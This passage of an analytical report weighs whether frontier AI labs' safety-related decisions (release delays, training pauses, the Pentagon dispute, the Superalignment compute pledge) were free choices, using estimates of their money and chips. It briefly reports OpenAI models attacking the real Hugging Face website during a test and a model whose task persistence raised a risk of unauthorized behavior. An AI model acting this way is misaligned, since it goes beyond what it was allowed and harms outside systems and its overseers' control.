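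| Usage limits and outages | Limits on paying customers suggest that demand exceeds capacity | Limits can steer users to dearer plans, and software faults cause outages |
| Prices for short-term capacity | A large premium suggests that buyers need chips immediately | A bill may look high only because the number of chips is unknown |
| Capacity leased to rivals | The seller prefers the rent to using the chips itself | A contract may prevent the seller from taking them back |
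| Executives' statements of shortage | A specific admission of lost sales is fairly good evidence | Talk of shortage also advertises demand and justifies spending |

Satellite images can show when buildings and cooling equipment are finished, and power estimates then help analysts work out how many chips a site can run. Epoch AI estimates that a campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had a capacity of over 600 megawatts and about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. H100-equivalents compare chips by how many simple calculations each can perform per second at its peak.

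Chip purchases give earlier notice of computing capacity, but a lab can't test models on chips that haven't been installed. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. They were equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69 percent of the AI capacity Google owned at the end of 2025 was operating.

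A company's claim that it is short of computing power is more believable when it is also paying for scarce chips. Amodei told a developer conference that Anthropic's rapid growth had sharply increased its need for computing power, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Parekh's *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*. Anthropic's signing of expensive leases at about the same time supports his statement. A company that claims a shortage while renting chips to a competitor is probably short only in the sense that it could sell more computing power than it has.

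### How much compute the three labs have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best public estimates of the compute that each lab used for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025, whether or not the lab owned the chips.

| Lab | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Starting point | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | OpenAI's disclosure that it used 1.9 gigawatts of power | What the power figure includes, and which chips used the power |
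| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Estimates of all Google's AI chips | The lab's share of them |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | A memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts | The figure comes from a rival |

For Anthropic, Epoch AI multiplies about 1,377 megawatts by 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents. For Google DeepMind, it starts with about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at Google and assigns 46 percent of them to the lab. Because the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI repeats each calculation many times with different plausible values. The 90 percent range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of the results.

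A separate calculation based on OpenAI's $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 gives 1.64 million, close to the main estimate. Anthropic's figures are less consistent. It had about three-quarters as much compute as OpenAI by power capacity, but reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing. Epoch AI suggests Anthropic's chips may have been cheaper, or much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year.

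The Google DeepMind estimate is the least certain, because the lab's share of Google's chips could plausibly be from a third to two-thirds. The ranges for all three labs overlap, and all three figures are almost a year old. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and that its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

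A lab's discretion depends more on how it divides its compute than on how much it has. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development (including training), which left roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for the latter. In 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of models, and experiments are often easier to postpone than customers' requests. A safety study that needed 20,000 H100-equivalents for three months would have taken about 2 percent of OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI could not plausibly have declined such a study for lack of chips, though it might have argued that it had better uses for them.

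### SpaceX rents Colossus to Anthropic

In May 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops the Grok models as well as rockets, disclosed that it was renting Anthropic AI chips in two groups of data centers, Colossus and Colossus II. According to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees for the first two months, and either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. The total is nearly $45 billion, according to the headline of a Bloomberg article (2026). Forlini reports that further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion by October.

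SpaceX evidently had more chips than it thought its own AI business needed. It rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic and wrote in its prospectus that it could train Grok 5 while renting capacity to others. It may also have needed the money. Its AI segment had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in one quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, and the full rent is $3.75 billion a quarter before the cost of running the chips. If SpaceX said that it lacked the chips to test Grok properly, the claim would be weak, because it could take chips back after 90 days, although it would lose the rent.

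The deal shows that Anthropic had plenty of money but too few chips. According to Techopedia, co-founder Tom Brown said the company would use Colossus for inference, which means running finished models for users. Anthropic could have moved chips from research to serving customers, or limited how much customers used, but it chose to pay a rival so that it could keep doing research and serving customers.

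The 90-day clause makes the deal less binding, because Anthropic can leave after paying about $3.75 billion of the $45 billion total. SpaceX can leave too, and PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic could easily afford that, but if no other supplier had enough chips to rent, it would have to serve fewer users or do less research.

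It is harder to tell whether Anthropic paid a high price. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's AI business had about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had rented all of them, $1.25 billion a month would be about $2.80 per H100-equivalent per hour, more than twice the $1.30 that a long-term H100 rental cost in August 2025. But SpaceX has added chips since the end of 2025, and if Anthropic received about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, it paid about the August 2025 price.

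### Google supplies a competitor while short itself

Google has less obvious slack than SpaceX. In October 2025 Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, told investors that supply would remain tight through 2026. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI, which supports her account. Yet in April 2026 Google and Broadcom agreed to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 to 2031, according to the investment firm inter.capital. That is about two and a half times the power of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025.

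Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025 and that slightly more than half would in 2026. Google Cloud runs Gemini for businesses, but it also rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and Google DeepMind cannot use the chips they rent.

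A chip shortage at Google DeepMind is therefore partly the result of Google's decision to sell computing capacity. If the lab's leaders said they had too few chips for safety testing, they might be right about their own allocation. Google's leaders could not make the same claim about the whole company without explaining why they put a competitor's rental payments ahead of the tests.

Timing limits this argument, because chips due in 2027 could not have helped anyone test a model in 2026. Google may also be unable to take back capacity it has already promised, so it had the most freedom before it signed. Google earns money from Anthropic as a customer and owns some of its shares, so it could have good business reasons to supply Anthropic even when its own teams wanted more chips, and the sales therefore do not mean that Google had idle chips.

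Anthropic had to arrange capacity years ahead and depend on a competitor to get it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from its orders. To depend on them less, Anthropic has begun leasing dedicated data centers under a program called Anthropic Direct. The program may give Anthropic more control later, but it could not have relieved a shortage in the summer of 2026 because Anthropic began signing the leases only around the end of September.

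### The price of renting at short notice

Anthropic's third-quarter accounts give a rough idea of what a chip shortage costs. The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which contributed to its $567 million operating loss. According to the filing, as quoted by Rijo, this compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. It made up about half of the quarter's computing bill, which Epoch AI puts at nearly $10 billion.

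Anthropic did not disclose the premium it paid for short-term compute, but a premium of 13 percent would account for the entire loss. If the premium was 50 percent, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion.

These contracts show that money can buy some compute quickly, and that Anthropic wanted the extra capacity badly enough to accept a loss. It was not necessarily forced to, since the alternative was slower growth, and a company with Anthropic's cash could have survived a few months of that.

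Anthropic also does not seem to have used prices to discourage customers. According to Nolan, price reductions from new model versions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A lab that only wanted to reduce demand would have raised prices. But competition may have prevented Anthropic from doing so, and newer models may need less compute for each answer.

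Anthropic's own caution partly caused the shortage. Amodei had said in 2025 that the company planned its compute around a low-growth scenario, so it was likely to run short if growth was strong. But according to Axios, OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced investors' demand for its shares by April 2026, while Anthropic had a reputation for discipline. Buying spare compute can thus reduce a lab's potential slack, because investors may become less willing to fund the lab.

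### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" over four years to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It also announced a team called Superalignment, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. In May 2024 both left and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 other members.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to that share. Half a dozen people who knew its work told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI set research budgets every quarter, but researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between, and the leaders routinely refused the team's flex requests too. Leike wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for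 compute".

The flex system suggests that OpenAI could find chips for new work between budgets. The team was short of compute mainly because leaders gave the chips to others. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share, and that he had no role in directing the team after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Cyert and March's account of bargaining inside companies would predict this. But the sources were anonymous and disagreed about whether the problems began before that dispute or only got worse after it.

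The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. Later in 2024, US senators asked in their *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) whether the company planned to honor the promise. OpenAI replied that it did, and that the compute had always been for safety work across the company, not one team. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said that many teams would contribute. But without published figures on those teams' compute use, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI is keeping the promise.

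According to Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that the team had received only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed not to recognize the term.

OpenAI's growth has made the promise much easier to keep. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is about 20,600, which was a serious sacrifice at the time but only 1.2 percent of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI had provided nothing until the last of the four years, it could have provided all four years' worth in that year with about 82,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of its capacity at the end of 2025. These figures would be higher if "secured" included chips on order,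 as it may have. Still, a shortage of chips is a much better excuse for the refusals in 2023 and 2024 than for OpenAI's failure to make up the difference since.

### When a shortage looks like restraint

A lab may restrict a new model because it lacks the chips to serve everyone. Suppose a model would need 400,000 chips to meet demand and its developer can spare 100,000. The lab offers the model to fifty companies and says it wants them to look for dangers first. That may be true, but the lab would have had to limit access anyway, so an outsider who praised its restraint could be wrong to think it had a choice. Both explanations are worth considering for the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

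The lab's response to getting more chips is better evidence of why it restricted the model. If it gets another 300,000 chips and still keeps the model from most customers, the shortage was not the main reason. If it opens access within days and reports no new safety results, the shortage probably was the main reason. The lab's choice of customers is also evidence, because a lab that is only short of chips could sell access to whoever pays most, while a lab worried about misuse would turn away some high bidders.

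A compute shortage also makes it cheaper to delay a release. If a lab can serve only a quarter of the customers who want a new model, a three-month delay loses it about a quarter of the sales it would lose if it could serve them all. The earlier estimate that a delay would cost Anthropic about $10 billion included $3.4 billion of extra revenue from the new model. Because its chips were already fully used, Anthropic might not have been able to earn all of that unless the new model needed less compute or customers would pay more for it.

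A lab can still choose how to use its chips when all of them are busy. For example, a lab with a million chips might use 500,000 to serve users, 400,000 to run experiments and 100,000 to train its next model. Suppose safety testers want 50,000 chips for three months. Taking them from users might drive customers away, taking them from experiments would cut that work by an eighth, and taking them from training would halve the chips available for the next model. The lab's leaders could choose any of these options, even if they disliked all three.

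Delaying the release would need no extra chips, and testers could use the chips the lab had set aside to serve the new model. A shortage of compute can therefore explain why a lab took a contested supplier's offer or tested a model too little, but it rarely explains why a lab had to release a model early. The main exception is a new model that needs much less compute to run than the old one, since releasing it would free chips for other work.

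## Lab decisions set against the slack of the day

In 2022 Anthropic kept its first chatbot private, although it had raised only about $700 million since its founding. A few months later Google rushed out a chatbot while holding more than $110 billion. A lab's slack does not determine how it will behave, but it can help outsiders judge whether the lab made a particular decision freely.

A lab that takes a contested deal or hurries a release is forced to do so if it lacks the slack to refuse or wait. A lab that does refuse or wait has shown that it could, but it remains unclear whether its leaders wanted to hold back or had no better option, for example because they were short of chips. When a lab holds back, its slack mostly shows how much it was risking.

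The estimates below count only money that a lab held or could reasonably expect on the date of the decision. For delays, they use the earlier rule that waiting three months costs 0.6 times a lab's quarterly revenue, scaled to the length of the delay.

### Anthropic holds back its first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, according to its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

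In April 2022 Anthropic announced a $580 million funding round, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, on top of $124 million raised the year before. It had almost no revenue. If it was spending $20 million a month, which is only a guess, the new money would have lasted 29 months. That was enough to survive on, but very little for a race against Google or Microsoft-backed OpenAI. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Anthropic could no longer expect more money from its largest backer.

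In the summer of 2022, Anthropic's leaders could not have known how much waiting would cost, because nobody had yet shown that millions of people would use a general-purpose chatbot. ChatGPT's success later made the decision look as though it had cost the company billions of dollars. According to a 2024 profile in *TIME*, Amodei worried that releasing Claude would set off a dangerous race.

The decision seems to have been voluntary. The company was small and might have lacked the chips and staff to serve millions of users, but it could have sold access to a few businesses, as it did the following year.

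### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, the language model behind its later chatbot Bard, in May 2021, but gave the public only limited access to it. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively, CNBC reported. Less than two months later, on February 6, 2023, Google announced Bard. It opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21.

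Alphabet's slack barely changed in between. It held about $116 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September 2022 and $114 billion at the end of December. That year it spent $59 billion buying back shares, almost exactly its free cash flow.

ChatGPT raised the likely cost of waiting, because Google now had a popular rival to lose users to. People might have got used to asking another company's chatbot instead of searching. Google's search business brought in about $162 billion in revenue in 2022, so losing 1 percent of that would have cost $1.6 billion, and losing 10 percent $16 billion. Alphabet could have covered either loss with part of what it spent on buybacks.

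The slack therefore suggests that Google chose both to keep the chatbot private and to rush it out. The slack was about the same each time, so it cannot explain why Google changed its mind. An outsider who looked only at Alphabet's accounts would have had no reason to expect the change.

In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that employees had urged Google not to launch Bard, and that Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance team, had overruled a risk evaluation. Gennai replied that she had reported the risks to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead with a limited experiment. Google's haste also hurt its parent company, Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value on the day news spread of a factual error in an advertisement for Bard.

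### Gulf money in July 2025

In his memo on Gulf investment, Amodei gave a more specific reason than the difficulty of living by a strict principle. According to *WIRED*, he wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without access to that money. He wanted investors who would have no control over the company, but he recognized that the prospect of future investment could give them influence anyway.

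Refusing Gulf money would not have endangered Anthropic in the short term. It had raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 and arranged a $2.5 billion credit line in May. The Information had reported that it expected to burn about $3 billion that year. At that rate, the March money and the credit line would have covered two years, without counting any older cash.

Whether Anthropic could have refused and stayed at the frontier depends on how much other investors would have provided. Bloomberg reported in late July that Anthropic was close to raising up to $5 billion, and in August that strong demand had pushed the figure up to $10 billion. On September 2 Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The investment firm ICONIQ led the round, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund was one of many other investors. Anthropic did not disclose the Qatari share, but if it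 was less than $8 billion, the other investors provided more than the original $5 billion.

Amodei had good reason in July to expect strong demand, because the press was already reporting that investors would value Anthropic at more than $150 billion, up from $61.5 billion in March. He could not have known that the round would more than double. Excess orders are an imperfect guide to real demand, but investors paid this $13 billion.

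The evidence of slack therefore favors calling the 2025 round a choice. Amodei's case was stronger for later years, when Anthropic expected to need much more money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026, but *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists four American firms as leaders of the $65 billion round in May. By then, investors outside the Gulf were evidently willing to supply sums that had looked out of reach a year earlier. That is a reason to doubt that Anthropic still needed Gulf money in 2026, but it would be unfair to judge a 2025 memo by it.

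Critics see the memo as a broken commitment. 虎嗅网's *不要恨达里奥，那会影响你的判断力* (2026), an opinion piece on a Chinese technology site, contrasts the memo with Amodei's earlier reservations about Gulf capital. In 2024 Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer of FTX's stake in the company, according to CNBC, though a fund owned by Abu Dhabi bought the largest part. That refusal cost Anthropic little because the money from the sale went to FTX's creditors. The memo concerned money that Anthropic itself would receive, so its leaders would give up more by refusing.

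### The Pentagon's terms

In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later asked the department to promise in writing not to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to 虎嗅网's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026). The department refused and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military work.

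Anthropic kept its limits. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in late February 2026 President Trump announced an order for every federal agency to give up Anthropic's products, and that the department then made the designation.

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract itself. About two weeks earlier, it had announced a $30 billion funding round, at a time when its annualized revenue was $14 billion. Even the full $200 million was less than 1 percent of the round and about 1.4 percent of annualized revenue.

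The penalties could have been much larger:

- **Government work:** Anthropic would lose its other federal customers as well as the Pentagon.
- **Military contractors:** companies that supply the military would have to keep Claude out of that work, and some might stop using it altogether.
- **Other customers:** businesses with no military contracts might worry about offending the government.
- **Suppliers:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at first claimed that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing capacity, both have military contracts.

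Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A loss of $5 billion would be 25 times the value of the contract, but Anthropic could have covered it from the February round. Losing Amazon and Google would have been far worse, because Anthropic could not have replaced their chips within weeks at any price. Anthropic argued that the law did not allow a ban broad enough to cause this. Its leaders were therefore accepting the lost revenue and a small risk of losing the chips.

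Anthropic clearly made this decision by choice, since the government was pressing it to give way. Some of its own investors also disagreed with the decision, but they evidently lacked the power to stop Amodei. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, relays complaints that he ignored experienced technology figures even on the Pentagon dispute.

The Pentagon disputed that surveillance or autonomous weapons were at issue. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote before the deadline that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. It wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. On this account, Anthropic gave up the contract over who should decide how Claude could be used.

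OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the night of the deadline. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It said it would enforce these limits by running the models only in the cloud, keeping its own safety software in place and involving staff with security clearances. Altman said OpenAI wanted to calm the dispute and had asked the department to offer every lab the same terms. Days later he conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added clearer wording on surveillance.

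OpenAI was even less dependent on the money. On the day of the deadline, it announced that it was raising up to $110 billion. Its existing Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.2 percent of that. The new agreement may have been worth more, but it would have had to be many times larger to matter to OpenAI's survival. Fear of the kind of penalty Anthropic faced is a more plausible source of pressure. But OpenAI's leaders did not claim that they had been forced, and the company's slack suggests that they chose to make the agreement.

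The two labs disagreed about which contract terms were good enough and how to deal with the government. A difference in money cannot explain their different decisions, since both could easily have done without the contract.

The dispute was unresolved when Anthropic filed to list its shares. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Nolan, the prospectus warns that customers could delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic's annualized revenue nevertheless rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May. The February decision was still risky, because nobody could have counted on this growth.

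### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and made it available only to selected organizations. It said it limited access because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software that defenders needed time to fix them first. About a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got access, along with more than 40 organizations that maintain important software.

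Anthropic still had most of the money from February, and its annualized revenue was more than $30 billion, or $7.5 billion a quarter. By the usual rule, withholding the model from the general market for three months would cost about $4.5 billion, which Anthropic could afford.

The limit may not have been a sacrifice at all, because Anthropic was short of chips that spring and might have had to restrict the model anyway. If so, $4.5 billion is too high an estimate of the cost.

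Anthropic's choice of customers supports the safety explanation. It offered up to $100 million in free usage to the selected organizations, many of which maintain open-source software and could pay little, so it was not simply selling scarce computing capacity to the highest bidders. But the launch partners also included some of the world's richest companies, which any seller would want as customers.

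Amodei counts the delay to Mythos among the costly things Anthropic has done for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the actions Amodei lists were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, in ways the public could not always see. Mowshowitz does not say which cases. Anthropic's financial slack suggests that it chose to delay Mythos, but the chip shortage makes this much less certain.

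### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, that it had delayed pre-training by more than a month to protect a new model's weights from theft. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. Anthropic did not date the delay or name the model, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026).

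On November 30, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

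The prospectus and the essay may describe the same delay, but the dates don't fit well, because the prospectus came out before November and described the delay as already done. The timing affects the verdict, because Anthropic had more than $120 billion throughout the second half of 2026 and could easily afford a delay then. If the delay in the prospectus happened in early 2025, when Anthropic had only a few billion dollars, it was a greater risk.

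Anthropic had ample slack at the time of the November delay, with about $86 billion usable even before its listing. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) dates the start of trading to November 19, eleven days before Amodei's announcement. If the next model reaches customers six weeks late, the delay would cost about $5 billion by the usual rule, most of it in 2027.

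Losing ground to competitors could matter more. Amodei points out that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could erase half of a three-month lead.

The delay could also have set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If Anthropic moved the chips to other useful work, it lost little computing time. Another commenter replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause. If Anthropic published the dates of its pre-training runs, outsiders could later check the first commenter's suggestion by comparing the gap between the next two runs with earlier gaps.

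Amodei's essay mentions two other delays. Anthropic had postponed the general release of some new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six-week figure to a model's release, but in the essay the figure refers to pre-training. The release delays probably cost more per week than the pre-training delay, because the models were finished and Anthropic could have been selling them.

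Slack suggests that all of these delays were chosen. At Nasdaq on November 19, Amodei had promised that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). Making that promise required no sacrifice, so the delays are better evidence of what he was willing to do. But a lab with nearly $250 billion risks little by waiting six weeks, so the delays do not show how it would behave if money were short.

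### OpenAI waits with less money

OpenAI's delays in 2026 are a harder test because the company had less slack. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for its newest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that some work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold.

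OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing development. In a July test, OpenAI's models attacked the real website Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. There was also early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that OpenAI shifted resources toward safety.

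In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. On September 28 it also held back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

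OpenAI's finances were getting worse at the time. Its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, while its revenue grew from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion. It may have had about $60 billion left in mid-August, assuming its cash burn sped up during the year. In September it was trying to raise $30 billion from investors who already thought it was growing too slowly.

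A two-week delay to OpenAI's next products would have cost about $600 million by the usual rule. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra cost perhaps $2 billion a month, based on the $10 billion in revenue OpenAI reportedly took in that quarter. OpenAI could afford either for a short time. In the worst case set out earlier, OpenAI at the end of September failed the affordability test for a three-month delay, yet it held a model back that same week. OpenAI did not promise to wait three months, so this does not contradict the test, but it shows that a lab short of slack can still delay a release.

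The delays may not have been entirely voluntary. OpenAI's own safety rules required stronger safeguards once a model came close to the Critical level, though its leaders had written those rules and could have changed them. OpenAI was also short of chips. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity. OpenAI therefore probably gave up less by holding back another model. 刘 also reports that some internet users suspect "paused for safety" could become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

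The safety explanation is more believable because OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training would add about 20 percent to the computing used for the monitored work. A lab that only wanted an excuse for a bad training run would have no reason to use that much extra computing while short of chips. However, the estimate is OpenAI's own, and outsiders cannot check whether the company devotes that much computing to monitoring.

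OpenAI also ruled out listing its shares in 2026. Altman called a listing unwise while safety and alignment work was unfinished, according to 虎嗅网. That could be restraint, since a listing might have brought in tens of billions of dollars. But investors were already reluctant to fill its private round, so a listing might have gone badly anyway. This low slack makes it harder to believe that OpenAI was giving anything up.

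### Earlier releases at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had plenty of slack in December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2. After Google's Gemini 3 won strong reviews, Altman had declared a "code red" at the start of the month and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and that the code red was not the reason for its release date.

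According to The Information, OpenAI held about $17.5 billion in cash and securities in the middle of 2025 and expected to burn about another $6 billion by the end of the year. With the $8.3 billion it raised in August, it would have ended the year with about $20 billion. That would have covered the $17 billion it then expected to burn in 2026, even without the $22.5 billion that SoftBank had agreed to invest by the end of 2025. Delaying the release by another month would have cost about $1 billion. This slack suggests that OpenAI chose to release when it did, whether or not it hurried.

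A few months earlier, in July 2025, Altman had postponed a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, because OpenAI wanted more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI released the model on August 5. The delay came just before the round that was five times oversubscribed, so OpenAI had the means to wait. It also stood to lose little money by waiting, because it planned to give the model away. Together, the two decisions suggest that OpenAI waited when a delay would lose it little money, though two cases are far too few to establish a habit.

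The closest Google case is the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available in March 2025, describing the early version as experimental, and published its first safety report about three weeks later. Alphabet held about $95 billion at the end of March, so the delay was more likely a choice than the result of limited resources. In September 2026, Demis Hassabis said that Amodei's call to slow down pointed in the right direction, according to 虎嗅网, but a lab gives up much less by agreeing with a proposal than by holding back a model.

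### The decisions compared

The table gives slack in money except where an entry mentions chips. "Cost" means what the lab seemed likely, at the time, to lose by refusing or waiting.

| Decision | Slack at the time | Cost | Stated reason | What slack favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | Up to $0.7 billion, almost no revenue | Unknown; very large in hindsight | Avoid a race; do safety research | Chosen, at real risk |
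| Google keeps its chatbot private, 2021–2022 | Over $110 billion | Small before ChatGPT | Risk to its reputation | Chosen |
| Google releases Bard, early 2023 | About $114 billion | Perhaps $2 billion to $16 billion | A limited experiment | Chosen |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report, March 2025 | About $95 billion | Negligible | An experimental version | Chosen |
| OpenAI postpones its open model, July 2025 | Round five times oversubscribed | Small | More safety tests | Chosen, at little cost |
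| Anthropic seeks Gulf money, July 2025 | About two years of burn; strong demand for shares | Slower growth if others did not invest | Stay at the frontier | Chosen for that round; less clear for later years |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About $20 billion, with $22.5 billion due | About $1 billion a month | The model was ready | Chosen |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | $30 billion just raised | $0.2 billion, plus billions in penalties and a small risk of losing suppliers | No mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Chosen, at real risk |
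| OpenAI accepts a Pentagon agreement, February 2026 | Up to $110 billion just announced | Small contract; possible retaliation | Limits protected; calm the dispute | Chosen, as far as money goes |
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Most of $30 billion, but few spare chips | Up to $4.5 billion | Let defenders fix flaws first | Chosen, but scarcity may have helped |
| OpenAI pauses training and holds back Astra versions, August–September 2026 | About $45 billion to $60 billion, falling fast; few spare chips | $0.6 billion for two weeks; later about $2 billion a month | Safeguards lagged behind | Probably chosen, with some pressure |
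| Anthropic delays pre-training, November 2026 | $132 billion before its listing, almost $250 billion after | About $5 billion, and part of its lead | Better security and alignment | Chosen, at little financial risk |

No row has "forced" in the last column. That could mean frontier labs are usually free to choose, but it could also reflect how the cases came to public attention. A lab that runs out of options may sell itself, lose its researchers or stop building frontier models, and then nobody would include its choices in a list of frontier labs' decisions. The cases also come from a period when investors were unusually eager to fund AI.

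The table also does not show that slack makes labs more careful. Anthropic held back with little money in 2022 and with a great deal in 2026, while Google made opposite decisions with the same amount. Twelve decisions by three labs, five of them Anthropic's, are too few to measure a relationship, and they are not independent, because when one lab releases a model, the others lose more by waiting. A single decision can still refute a general claim. Anthropic's in 2022 shows that a lab without a fortune does not have to release its best model at once, and Google's release of Bard shows that a rich lab does not always take its time.

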